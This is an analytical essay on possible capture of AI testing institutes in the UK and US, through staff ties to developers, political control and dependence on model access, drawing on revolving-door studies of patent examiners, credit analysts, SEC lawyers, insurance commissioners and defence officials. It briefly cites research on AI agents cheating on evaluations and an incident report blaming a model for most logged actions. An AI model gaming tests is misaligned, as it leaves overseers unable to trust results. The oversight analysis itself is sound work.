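In September 2026 the institute learned that it could quickly lose access altogether. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the US government had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said that the developers were American companies and that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure first.

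Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to the institute. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the technology journalist Ross Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

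The dispute ended, at least for now, on 12 October, when Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

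In August the institute's incident report blamed Anthropic's Mythos 5 for 17 of the 19 actions it covered, and in September Anthropic withheld the next version. There is no sign that Anthropic was retaliating for the report. The White House request applied to OpenAI too, and the official gave a reason unrelated to the institute's findings.

Still, the institute's managers now know that they can lose access to a model within days and that a minister may have to negotiate to get it back. Since September they have had a reason to avoid offending the White House as well as the developers.

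### The American halt in publication

The US center used to publish research much like the UK institute's. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, for instance, discussed how AI agents cheat in tests. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the center to stop issuing public reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Findings about particular models disappeared, but the center did not stop publishing altogether, since NIST was still issuing guidance on testing methods in November.

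Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, ABC News reported. A company that feared the center's tests would be unlikely to make that request, although OpenAI may prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator with the power to fine it. There is no public evidence that a developer asked for the halt.

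Critics fear that the center's informal reporting to a White House office will soften its findings, while supporters think the arrangement could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a better-funded center might run harder tests while telling the public less about them.

Outsiders have little chance of finding out, because the White House has also kept its voluntary testing framework private. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined to give key documents on the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under freedom of information law. The administration and the nonprofit had reached an agreement in September.

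The US center became much less open under Chris Fall, who had replaced Collin Burns and had no background at a frontier developer. The UK institute published some of its most critical findings while a former OpenAI manager was its chief technology officer. Two institutes with such different budgets are too few to show that staff ties don't matter. But in 2026 a political decision changed what the US center published far more visibly than any hiring decision did.

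### How to tell the influences apart

Staff ties, dependence on access and political control should affect findings in different ways. If ties to a former employer matter, a tester who came from OpenAI would likely be more lenient with OpenAI's models than with Anthropic's. If the institute fears losing access, it would likely be lenient with every developer whose next model it wants to test, whoever runs the test. Political control would likely produce sudden changes across the whole institute after a decision by ministers or the White House. Those changes may affect only what is published, while the private results remain as severe as before.

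No published study appears to link an institute's findings to its testers' careers. A study could do so by having several people, with and without ties to a developer, test the same version of its model. Ties would include a past job there, a current job application, or shares in the company, unless the tester has sold them, as Ian Hogarth did.

It would not be enough to compare the two groups on one model, because people from developers may simply be better testers. Each group should also test a model from another company. Suppose that testers with no ties break OpenAI's model in 60% of sessions and Anthropic's in 50%. Former OpenAI staff break OpenAI's in 65% and Anthropic's in 70%. They look stricter than their colleagues on both models, but their lead is 20 points on Anthropic's and only 5 on OpenAI's:

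effect of the tie = (65 − 60) − (70 − 50) = −15 percentage points

These invented results would suggest that former OpenAI staff were going easier on their old employer, even though they broke its model more often than anyone else. The true effect could be larger than 15 points, since people who know a company's methods ought to be especially good at attacking its models. It could also be smaller if the former OpenAI staff were better at the techniques that work on Anthropic's models. Including former Anthropic staff as a third group would help settle that.

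The study would need about 320 sessions for each combination of group and model, or roughly 1,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect at the usual level of statistical significance. At six hours a session, that is about 7,800 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. It would need more sessions if the same few testers did many each. Banking researchers can study the effects of expertise using decades of existing records, but an AI institute would have to create its own.

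A cheaper experiment would test how staff word their reports, since a tester who hopes for a job has more reason to be gentle there. Researchers could give the results of a finished test to staff with and without ties to the developer, and ask them to rate how serious the flaws are and write a public summary. Only half would see the developer's name. If former OpenAI staff were milder only when they saw OpenAI's name, that would suggest loyalty or hopes of a job. If they were milder in both cases, they probably regard such flaws as less serious in general. The main difficulty is that experienced testers may recognise a model from its answers.

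Five bodies have tested GPT-5.5, but their results are not a substitute. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology and Apollo its honesty, so their results can't be compared. The British and American institutes both tested hacking, but their conclusions differ in tone. The UK institute reported a success rate of 90.5% on its expert tasks with five tries at each, up from 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlap. The US center's experts saw a marginal improvement over a different model, GPT-5.3-Codex. These differences could come entirely from the tasks and the choice of earlier model. Neither institute has published which of its testers used to work at OpenAI.

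The UK institute could run the experiment on wording without a developer's permission, because it already has the test results and its employees' career histories. But it would have an interest in the outcome, so outside researchers could design the study, keep the data confidential and agree with the institute in advance to publish whatever they found.

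## Whether officials who later joined industry had treated it more gently

Officials who later joined industry had often treated it more gently, but mainly when dealing with the firm that later hired them. US patent examiners granted more patents to their future employers, and credit rating analysts gave theirs inflated ratings. The evidence on how they treated other firms is mixed. Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for law firms specialising in defence work had been tougher than their colleagues, while state insurance commissioners who later joined the industry had been softer on insurers in general.

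Researchers reached these findings by identifying officials who had moved to industry, then comparing the decisions those officials had made in their old jobs with other people's decisions, or with the same officials' decisions about other firms. This method is limited because a later job in industry is only a rough sign that an official had been hoping for one. An official who courted a company for years without getting an offer counts as someone who stayed, which makes leavers and stayers look more alike than they should. If everyone at an agency hopes to leave for industry, both groups might be equally lenient, and comparing them would not reveal that leniency.

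### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

Patent examiners are probably the most like AI testers of the officials studied in this way. They have degrees in the subjects they examine and make technical judgements about other people's inventions. Their supervisors have little time to check their work, so even junior examiners have a lot of discretion. Many leave within a few years for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a law firm may pay a new patent attorney up to $160,000.

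Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent applications from 2001–2015 with the examiner who decided each one and the law firm that filed it. Examiners granted 63% of the applications. The researchers then used public lists of registered patent practitioners to see which examiners had joined which law firms. Examiners who later joined a law firm had decided about 7% of the applications.

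Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions on the future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on other firms' applications, and adjusted for each firm's usual grant rate. A simple comparison of grant rates would be misleading, because a law firm that hires examiners may also write better applications, and an examiner who leaves for a law firm may be generous to everyone.

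The adjustment is easiest to follow with a single examiner. The grant rates here are invented, but they are chosen to give the effect that the researchers estimated. Suppose that examiners in general grant 63% of all applications and 66% of those from law firm A, so firm A's applications are slightly better than average. One examiner, who will later join firm A, grants 68% of other firms' applications and is therefore 5 points more generous than average. We would expect this examiner to grant 66 + 5 = 71% of firm A's applications. If the true figure is 79.5%, then

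extra leniency = 79.5 − (66 + 5) = 8.5 percentage points

For every 1,000 applications from their future employers, examiners granted an estimated 85 patents that the firms would not otherwise have received, with a margin of error from about 34 to 135. If the estimate isn't adjusted for how readily each examiner grants patents in general, it rises to between 110 and 120.

Examiners also decide how much a patent covers. A patent application's claims define what nobody else may make or use, and a strict examiner insists on extra words that narrow them. Examination usually adds about 65 words to an application's shortest independent claim, but it added 11 to 14 fewer words when the law firm handling the application later hired the examiner. These figures are less reliable than the grant rates, because the text of the claims contained errors that the researchers could not correct.

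### Whether the examiners simply liked those firms

An examiner might have an innocent reason both to approve a firm's applications and to join it later, such as a high opinion of its work. Examiners are unlikely to have picked easy applications from firms they liked, because the patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random.

To test whether examiners favoured their future employers simply because they admired them, Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded the firms that had hired each examiner and looked at other firms nearby. Someone who takes a job in Chicago probably considered several employers there. Examiners' grant rates were 5 percentage points higher for firms in the same postal district as their future employer, and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city. Admiration for the future employer would not explain the higher grant rates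 for its neighbours.

Examiners also favoured their future employers more in years of strong job growth, by an average of 16 points compared with 7.4 points in years of weak growth. This suggests that job prospects explain at least part of the favouritism, since the national economy affects an examiner's chance of getting a job at a law firm but should not affect their opinion of it.

Another test used the colleges that examiners had attended before joining the patent office. Like many people, the examiners tended to look for work near their old college. Those who later left for law firms had granted more patents to firms near their college, but those who stayed in government had not. Loyalty to a home region would presumably have affected both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

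Together these tests are strong evidence that the prospect of a job influenced decisions, but they do not show that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann thought a tacit understanding was more likely, since people may avoid annoying someone they could soon ask for a favour.

### Weaker patents for future employers

Granting more patents would do no harm if the other examiners had been too strict. To test whether they had been, Tabakovic and Wollmann counted how often later patents cited each patent, a common though imperfect measure of an invention's importance. If an examiner lets weaker applications through, the resulting patents should receive fewer citations on average.

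Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations, a larger drop than the extra grants alone can explain. Suppose that 1,000 applications would normally produce 630 patents and leniency adds another 85. Even if nobody cited those 85, the average number of citations would fall by only 12%. The gap may be partly chance, because the margin of error on the 21% estimate runs from about 2% to 33%. Or the future employers may have sent these examiners weaker applications than usual, in which case the grant rates understate the leniency.

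Overall, the patents granted by the examiners who left received 6–9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. These examiners also approved applications from all firms at a rate about 4.5 percentage points higher, without an obvious loss of quality. Their judgement was worse mainly when the applicant was a future or likely employer.

### Credit analysts in their last year

Credit analysts work for private rating agencies, which grade companies on how likely they are to repay their debts. Companies sometimes hire the analysts who grade them.

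In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated, comparing their ratings with those other agencies gave the same companies. If a company's finances had improved, the other agencies should have raised their ratings too, so a rise only at the departing analyst's agency probably had another cause. They found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no sign of inflation for the other companies the analysts rated. Market measures of the employers' creditworthiness also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

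This comparison deals well with the worry that lenient people prefer industry, because a generally lenient analyst would have inflated other companies' ratings too. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the inflation at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small next to the ordinary differences between companies' ratings.

Barney Frank, a former congressman, argued that it goes against human nature to criticise a company and then hope that it hires you. Elisabeth Kempf quoted him in *The Job Rating Game* (2019), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, which summarised her research on analysts at the rating agency Moody's and the investment banks that hired some of them. Banks put together many of the securities that agencies rate, so an analyst who wanted a job at a bank might rate its securities generously to please it, or accurately to show skill.

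Kempf measured accuracy, so a rating that was too harsh counted against an analyst as much as one that was too generous. About 27% of the analysts were later hired away, and they had been more accurate than their colleagues. According to ProMarket, their ratings of their future employers' securities were on average no less accurate than their other ratings, but became less accurate during their last year at Moody's.

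The timing matters for the same reason as the hiring booms in the patent study. An analyst who had always favored a bank should have rated it too generously all along. A decline just before the move fits better with an analyst who has begun job talks, or who already has an offer and no longer needs to impress anyone with careful work. These two explanations are hard to separate, but under the second, ratings of every bank should have become careless in the analyst's last year, and the decline Kempf found concerned the future employer.

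Ben Lourie found something similar among analysts. Before joining a company, they became too optimistic about it and also too pessimistic about its rivals. An official who already knows their next employer can help it by being strict with its competitors, which an outsider could easily mistake for independence.

### Lawyers who were tougher before they left

The best evidence that industry rewards toughness comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms, 11% had gone elsewhere and 58% were still at the SEC.

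The researchers measured strictness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Charging a chief executive makes an influential enemy and usually leads to a harder fight. The researchers did not count wins and losses, because 93% of the cases settled, and both strong and weak cases can end in a settlement.

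The lawyers who joined private firms differed little as a group from the other lawyers, although they won higher damages in cases where the SEC collected any. The difference was clearer for lawyers who went to firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose future firms had defended clients in two of the sample's cases had won about 28% more in damages than lawyers whose future firms had done so in one. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

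Specialist firms may have hired the best lawyers, who would have been tough anyway. The researchers controlled for the seriousness of each case, whether the lawyer had gone to an elite law school, and the lawyer's experience. They also used such facts to estimate each lawyer's chance of leaving, and including that estimate barely changed the results. Ability alone is therefore a less likely explanation, though law schools and case counts are crude measures of talent. Under either explanation, the SEC's cases were tougher when these lawyers handled them.

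These results provide very little evidence about favours to a particular employer, because none of the lawyers joined a firm that they had faced in one of these cases. A lawyer at the SEC could build a reputation by being tough on one law firm's clients and then join a different firm. In the patent study, by contrast, the future employer was the firm whose applications the examiner had decided.

The researchers also found some signs of leniency. Lawyers who worked in Washington and later joined specialist firms were less likely to have been involved in criminal proceedings, and cases against defence firms that employed many former SEC lawyers brought in lower damages. In their last year, departing lawyers were less likely to charge a chief executive. But the researchers made about fifteen such comparisons, and among that many, one or two can look significant by chance. Only 15 departing lawyers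 had cases both in their last year and earlier, and their strictness did not differ measurably between the two periods.

The study covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss any favours a lawyer did by dropping an investigation. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached the courts. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of dropped investigations in cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly ignore. If lawyers usually did favours by not filing, they should have been softer in these cases instead. They were not, but the SEC does not publish the investigations it drops, so outsiders cannot check directly.

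### Commissioners who were softer on the whole industry

In each US state, an insurance commissioner orders examinations of insurers' finances to check that they can pay their customers' claims, and decides what to do about any problems found. An insurer must have an examination at least every five years, but the commissioner can order one earlier. Examinations last eight months on average and can cost the insurer millions of dollars. At worst, they lead to a public correction of the insurer's accounts or a state takeover.

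In *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, Tenekedjieva (2021) traced the careers of 271 state insurance commissioners who held office between 2000 and 2018. About 37% later worked in the insurance industry. Because some states are stricter than others, she compared each state under commissioners who later joined the industry with the same state under those who did not. She also adjusted for national changes from year to year, the insurance department's budget and staff, and the number of insurers based in the state.

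Insurance commissioners who later joined the industry carried out about 9% fewer examinations than other commissioners. They might have been choosing their targets more skilfully, so Tenekedjieva looked at early examinations, which a skilled commissioner would order at the first sign of trouble. The future industry employees were about 14% less likely to order one. Unlike other commissioners, they were no more likely to step in early when an insurer had less capital.

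Commissioners who later joined the industry were also 7% less likely to force an insurer to correct its accounts after an examination. The gap was 10% for large insurers, the most likely future employers, and 18% for early examinations of large insurers. These commissioners did not make up for this with heavier penalties, as they suspended about a quarter fewer insurers' licences. They were therefore more lenient in general, and most lenient where they had the most discretion and the most to gain.

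Shortly before leaving office, these commissioners began examining insurers as often as their colleagues did, but the results were no harsher. Tenekedjieva suggested that the visits served as job interviews, in which insurers got an easy examination and commissioners met possible employers. The commissioners would have seemed to be getting stricter to anyone who looked only at their activity.

Her main evidence against the idea that lenient people simply prefer industry is that these commissioners became stricter when states tightened their rules on later jobs. A change in the law would not change their character. Leniency also seems to have affected how life insurers reported their finances. During the 2008 financial crisis, they overstated the value of their bonds by a quarter to a third more in states where future industry employees had been in charge. This evidence is weaker than the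 evidence from examinations because it compares different states at a single time.

In *Regulator performance, regulatory environment and outcomes*, Grace and Phillips found no evidence that car insurance prices differed significantly with insurance commissioners' careers in states that regulate those prices. The Revolving Door Project quotes their description of commissioners who moved to industry as only "mildly lenient" when setting rates. Leniency over solvency is politically safer than leniency over rates until an insurer fails, because drivers notice a higher premium at once but few customers can tell that an insurer is short of capital.

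### Why the results differ

| Officials | How researchers measured strictness | Towards the future employer | Towards other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Grants, width of claims, later citations | More lenient, with weaker patents | Slightly more lenient, with better patents |
| Corporate credit analysts | Ratings compared with other agencies' | More lenient before moving | No sign of leniency |
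| Analysts at Moody's | Accuracy of ratings | Less accurate in the last year | More accurate |
| SEC lawyers | Damages, criminal proceedings, charges against chief executives | Not tested, as none joined a firm they had faced | Tougher, if they later joined specialist firms |
| Insurance commissioners | Examinations, corrected accounts, penalties | More lenient towards large insurers, the likeliest employers | More lenient |

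The results conflict less than they first appear to. Three of the five studies could compare how officials treated their future employers with how they treated other firms. In all three, the future employer got a better deal, at least towards the end, while the officials' work on other firms was at least as good as their colleagues'. The SEC results are consistent with the finding about other firms, but they can't show whether future employers got a better deal.

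Insurance commissioners are the exception, since they were lenient towards the whole industry. One reason may be the jobs they wanted. Among those whose later insurance jobs Tenekedjieva could classify, 54% had worked in government relations, where contacts and goodwill matter more than skill at finding weak accounts. By contrast, a specialist law firm wants to know how the SEC builds a case, so an SEC lawyer gains by building strong ones. Tenekedjieva herself attributed the difference mainly to the level of government, because other research had found state regulators more lenient than federal ones.

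It also matters whether strictness hurts an official's potential employer. When an SEC lawyer wins large damages, the defendant pays, and the lawyer's future firm may even gain because companies fear the SEC. When a commissioner forces an insurer to correct its accounts, that insurer may be the one that would have offered the commissioner a job.

The number of possible employers also affects the results. A patent examiner deals with many law firms but would consider working for only some of them. With the others, the examiner has no motive except to do good work, so researchers can see the examiner's ordinary standards. Commissioners oversee an average of 160 insurers each, but those insurers belong to one industry and may share a view of which commissioners are reasonable.

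### What to expect where there are few developers

An AI tester has even fewer firms to choose from. The US center has agreements with only five developers, so a tester who was lenient towards possible employers would be lenient towards almost everything the center tests.

The patent estimates show how easily a researcher could miss this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tester who will later join one of the five favours it by 8.5 percentage points and favours the other four by 5 points each, as examiners did with firms near their future employer. The average is

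(8.5 + 4 × 5) ÷ 5 = 5.7 percentage points

But a researcher who compared the tester's work on the future employer's models with work on the other four developers' models would find a gap of only 3.5 points, and would mistake the 5 points that all five developers share for the tester's normal standard. The experiment proposed earlier, which compares testers' results on two developers' models, has the same weakness when used to study hopes of a job instead of loyalty to an old employer.

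The patent study suggests a way around this. A researcher could compare the reports the same testers wrote when developers were hiring heavily with those they wrote when developers were not. If reports on every developer were milder during the hiring booms, after allowing for changes in the models, hopes of an industry job would be a plausible cause. But the institutes had only three years of records, and the models they tested kept changing, so a convincing study was not yet possible.

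For now, the most likely pattern at an institute is the one the economic models suggested, in which staff test energetically but are gentle with all the large developers when wording and publishing the results. The SEC results support the prediction of energetic testing, since the lawyers who joined specialist firms had been the tougher ones. The insurance results suggest that leniency could also affect whether testers run an optional extra test, because Tenekedjieva found her largest effects in early examinations, which commissioners did not have to order.

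A tester who has an offer from one developer no longer needs to please the others and might treat them as rivals, as the analysts in Lourie's research did. Tenekedjieva looked for such behaviour among commissioners about to leave and found none. An institute could still check whether a departing tester's last reports become milder about one developer and harsher about the rest.

The effects could be smaller at AI testing institutes than at the patent office, because a patent examiner decides alone, while a red team works together and several people see the results. They could also be larger, because a tester who joins a developer may get a much bigger raise than an examiner who joins a law firm.

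Many of the best-known moves at the institutes were in the other direction, from developers into government, and there is less evidence about such recruits. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Conflicted Regulators* (2024) describes SEC staff who reviewed the accounts of their former accounting firms' clients. Their oversight was weaker, even though they were not judging their old employers directly. The effect faded with time and was smaller for people who had held other jobs in between, as Paul Christiano had before he joined the US center.

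deHaan and colleagues found no such effect among SEC lawyers. In a smaller sample of 195 observations, of which 141 involved lawyers who had come from private law firms, the newcomers were neither softer nor tougher than the rest. A lawyer in court faces an opponent and a judge, so leniency would be easier to notice there than in a desk review. Most AI testing is closer to the desk review.

The length of a tester's stay may matter as much as where the tester came from. Insurance commissioners who completed at least a year in office served for five years on average, so their last year made up about a fifth of their time in office. The last year makes up half the stay of a tester who spends two years at an institute before joining a developer.

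## What staff flows, share prices and contracts show in banking and defence

More US bank regulators left for the private sector when their agencies were issuing the most severe orders against banks. Defence companies' share prices rose when someone from the company got a senior post at the Pentagon. These findings come from studies of whole agencies, companies and markets. Unlike the studies of patent examiners and insurance commissioners, they don't show how any one official decided a case. But they cover many more people and can reveal benefits to a company that would not appear in any single decision.

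### Staff flows when enforcement rises

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected CVs from a professional networking site for *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* because official labour surveys include only a handful of bank examiners. They found 34,064 people who had worked for a US banking regulator and tracked their jobs year by year from 1988 to 2013.

The researchers compared two explanations of the revolving door. If banks give jobs in return for leniency, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when their agency is being strict. If working in regulation instead teaches skills that become more valuable as the rules become more demanding, more people should both join and leave the agencies in strict periods. The researchers measured strictness by counting severe formal orders, such as orders to stop a practice and terminations of deposit insurance,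 for each agency in each state and year.

More people joined the agencies, and more left, in places and periods with more of these orders. The effect on arrivals was about six times the effect on departures. The pattern also held when the researchers compared states within the same year, so the national economy does not explain it. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the results fitted schooling better than an exchange of favours, but they called the evidence "admittedly naïve".

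Agencies issue more orders when banks are in trouble, even if the examiners are no stricter than before, so the number of orders partly measures the health of the banks rather than only the strictness of examiners. Totals also don't show which examiners left. If 30 of an agency's 1,000 examiners leave in a quiet year and 34 in a strict one, all 34 could still be the agency's most lenient examiners, whom banks hired for that reason. And a bank that has just received an order needs people who know how to comply with it, so it may hire more former regulators regardless of how they behaved in office.

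Schooling could have a drawback of its own, because officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules benefit when the rules are complicated. A tester at an AI institute might similarly prefer an elaborate test that developers need a former tester to understand. Such a test would make the institute look strict but might be no better at finding dangers.

The CVs also allow a partial check of Bond and Glode's model, in which agencies lose staff during a banking boom, starting with the best. More regulators did leave in good times, but people with advanced degrees were no more affected by the economy than their colleagues. They left about two years sooner than others, in good times and bad. The median stay was six years. Stays have also become shorter. About 88% of people who became regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

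Researchers could use the same method to study the UK institute, but their sample would be much smaller, and people who do secret work may be less willing to post their careers online.

### The same banks under two supervisors

A better way to measure strictness is to have two supervisors examine the same bank. Under US law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks at fixed intervals, so neither can choose the easy ones. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare the two supervisors' ratings.

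Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, according to the version of *Inconsistent Regulators* published in 2014. State supervisors then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The rules were identical, so the difference came from the people and agencies applying them. Banks that had received more lenient treatment from their state supervisor were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

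In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that industry capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. But a year later they reported no support for corruption, including the revolving door, as a reason for the states' leniency. They attributed the leniency to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. According to Lucca and colleagues, the study even found that more state supervisors left for the private sector where they had given harsher ratings.

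The evidence is much stronger for the gap in strictness than for its cause, because the law fixed the rotation but nobody assigned which supervisors would have revolving-door careers. Still, the study shows that large differences in strictness can arise for reasons other than job prospects. Both reasons it identified could apply to AI testing. The US center has much less money than the UK institute, and a government that wants developers to invest in its country has a motive similar to a state supervisor's concern for local banks.

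### Share prices when people join the Pentagon

Investors have money at stake in guessing whether a company will benefit from the revolving door. An event study uses their guesses. Researchers first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then calculate how much they moved beyond that on the day of some news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares follow the market, and α is their usual return on a day when the market does not move. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 0.5%, the shares should rise by 0.6%. If they rise by 1.42% instead, the abnormal return is the difference, 0.82%.

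*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) found that a listed company's share price rose by an average of 0.82% in one day when a president chose someone with links to the company for a senior Pentagon post. The study covered 85 pairings of an appointee and a company, from the presidency of George H. W. Bush to that of Barack Obama. For a company worth $10 billion, such a rise is worth $82 million.

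The researchers tested several other explanations. Share prices did not rise on dates they picked from the months before each announcement, when no one was appointed. The effect remained after they allowed for movements in the rest of the industry, so investors were not simply expecting the Pentagon to be friendlier to all suppliers. Prices also rose by a similar 0.93% in 19 cases where the person had already left the company, so the rise was not a response to a poor executive leaving.

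These averages probably understate what an appointment was worth, because investors had often guessed it in advance. If they already think an appointment is 60% likely, the share price includes 60% of its value and the announcement adds only the other 40%. A rise of 0.4% on the day would then imply a full value of

0.4% ÷ 0.4 = 1%

The average rise was larger, at 1.20%, when the choice was less expected. *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door* (Koch, Luechinger and Moser, 2024) used prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to allow for what investors already expected. It studied executives and directors who joined the cabinet in Donald Trump's first term or under Joe Biden, and found large rises in their companies' share prices when the prediction markets moved sharply in the nominee's favour.

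There is also contrary evidence. An earlier study cited by Luechinger and Moser found that important news about Dick Cheney, including news about his health, did not significantly affect the share prices of companies connected to him. Cheney had run the oil services company Halliburton before he became vice president, so investors had good reason to look for favours.

A rise in the share price shows that investors expected higher profits, but it doesn't show why. They may have thought that the appointee would do the company favours, or that its managers would find it easier to get a meeting. Luechinger and Moser found it hard to think of explanations other than conflicts of interest. But an executive who spent years developing a missile may sincerely think it is the best one available. That belief could benefit the company and lead the Pentagon to buy the wrong missile, even if the appointee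 wanted nothing from the company.

### Share prices and risk when companies hire officials

Share prices also rose when companies hired former Pentagon appointees, by 0.79% on the day and 1.05% over two days. This evidence is weaker because the result depended partly on a few extreme cases.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) reported something similar in finance. It studied executives hired between 2001 and 2015 who had worked for bodies such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It found that a company's share price rose by an average of 0.6% on the day it announced such a hire, or 0.8% if the person became a director or one of the top three executives. Companies also paid former regulators more than comparable executives.

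A well-paid job given only as a reward for past leniency would not make the share price rise, because the company would already have had the benefit of the leniency and the salary would be a new cost. Investors must have expected something further, such as expertise or useful contacts. They might also have expected future favours if, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the job encouraged the next official to be lenient. We can't tell from the price rise which of these they expected.

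The companies' behaviour after the hire is more informative. In the next quarter, measures of their risk fell and their risk management increased. The change was largest when the new executive came from an agency that supervises companies' financial safety, and the researchers did not find it among unregulated companies. If the hire had protected a bank from its supervisor, the bank would have had less reason to be careful, so this suggests that companies wanted the former regulators' expertise. But a bank that had already decided to become safer might hire a former regulator to help, in which case the hire would not have caused the change.

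None of this reveals how the new executives had behaved as regulators. A lenient official can still become a good risk manager.

Event studies would be of little use for studying AI testers. The Pentagon appointees in the study needed Senate confirmation, and investors reacted most to those in the highest posts. Few investors would hear that a red-teamer had joined Google, and the news would hardly affect the share price of such a large company.

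### Contracts after a hire

Contracts are a more direct measure of what a company gains. For the published version of *The value of the revolving door* (2014), Luechinger and Moser added data on government purchases and found that companies connected to Pentagon appointees received a larger volume of contracts.

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, a more recent study, covers the whole executive branch and examines the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies. A company was more likely to win government contracts after it appointed a former official who had left an agency within the previous two years. The study interprets this as a sign that companies benefit from the official's knowledge, which is most useful while it is fresh. However, an official's contacts also fade as old colleagues move on, so they could also explain the timing.

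The same study found that after such an appointment, the company and the government were more likely to renegotiate simple contracts, and the changes made them more expensive for the public. Unforeseeable technical problems may justify renegotiating a contract for a new fighter aircraft, but that excuse is weaker for a simple purchase. A former official may know how low a company can bid and still raise the price later. Using that knowledge would be a misuse of expertise and would not require a favour from anyone still in government.

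### Counting former Pentagon officials

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has twice counted former Pentagon officials at defence contractors. It matched Pentagon staff records with tax records, so its counts did not depend on what the companies reported.

GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) found 2,435 former senior and procurement officials working for 52 contractors in 2006. Seven contractors employed about 65% of them. From a sample of 125 people, the auditors estimated that at least 422 could have worked on contracts belonging to their old agency or command. At least nine could have worked on contracts they had overseen or made decisions about while in government.

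Those figures do not show wrongdoing. The law allowed such work if, for example, enough time had passed or the former official stayed behind the scenes. The auditors found no violations, but they had not designed their questions to find them.

GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) counted 1,718 former officials at 14 contractors in 2019. This count covered far fewer companies than the 2006 one, so it doesn't show that the revolving door had slowed. The report also shows how much hiring depends on what a company sells. BAE Systems, which develops weapons, had $3.1 billion in Pentagon contracts and employed 108 of the former officials. Atlantic Diving Supply, which provides mainly commercial products or services, had contracts of almost the same value but employed ten at most.

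The count fits two explanations. A weapons company may have more use for people who know what the armed forces need. It may also gain more from influence, because officials have more discretion when they buy a weapon that does not exist yet than when they buy standard goods.

Other counts differ mainly because researchers define the revolving door differently. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that more than half of the companies it studied had at least one person in a top position who had worked for an executive agency. It also cites a figure that 31% of financial companies had a former official of a financial regulator as a director or senior executive. Many people also move to jobs outside their old field. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that only 128 of 495 people who moved to large listed US companies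 stayed in the same sector, although same-sector moves were more common in finance and defence.

GAO's findings also suggest that AI developers with records like the contractors' could honestly report far fewer former testers than they employ. In 2008 the contractors' records showed 1,263 former officials, about half the true number. In 2021 the ten companies that provided data reported 816, while GAO found 1,149. Some companies said that their divisions kept different records or that their systems did not show which agency a person had worked for.

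### The Druyun case

Darleen Druyun was a senior procurement official at the US Air Force when Boeing was trying to lease it tanker aircraft for $20 billion. According to GAO, she negotiated jobs at Boeing for herself, her daughter and her son-in-law while she was dealing with the company. Luechinger and Moser write that, in return for her own job, she gave Boeing an inflated price and confidential information about a competitor.

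Druyun went to prison, as did Boeing's former chief financial officer, who had pleaded guilty in the case. The government cancelled the lease, and Boeing paid $615 million in 2006. The case shows that an official can trade public money for a job even in a country with auditors, a free press and laws against it.

Druyun's conviction is very little evidence of how common such deals are. One conviction suggests about two deals if the authorities catch half of them, but about 500 if they catch one in 500. Her deal was unusually easy to prove, because she negotiated for several members of her family while a huge contract was pending. If an official is lenient in the hope of a job but never discusses one, prosecutors have no deal to find.

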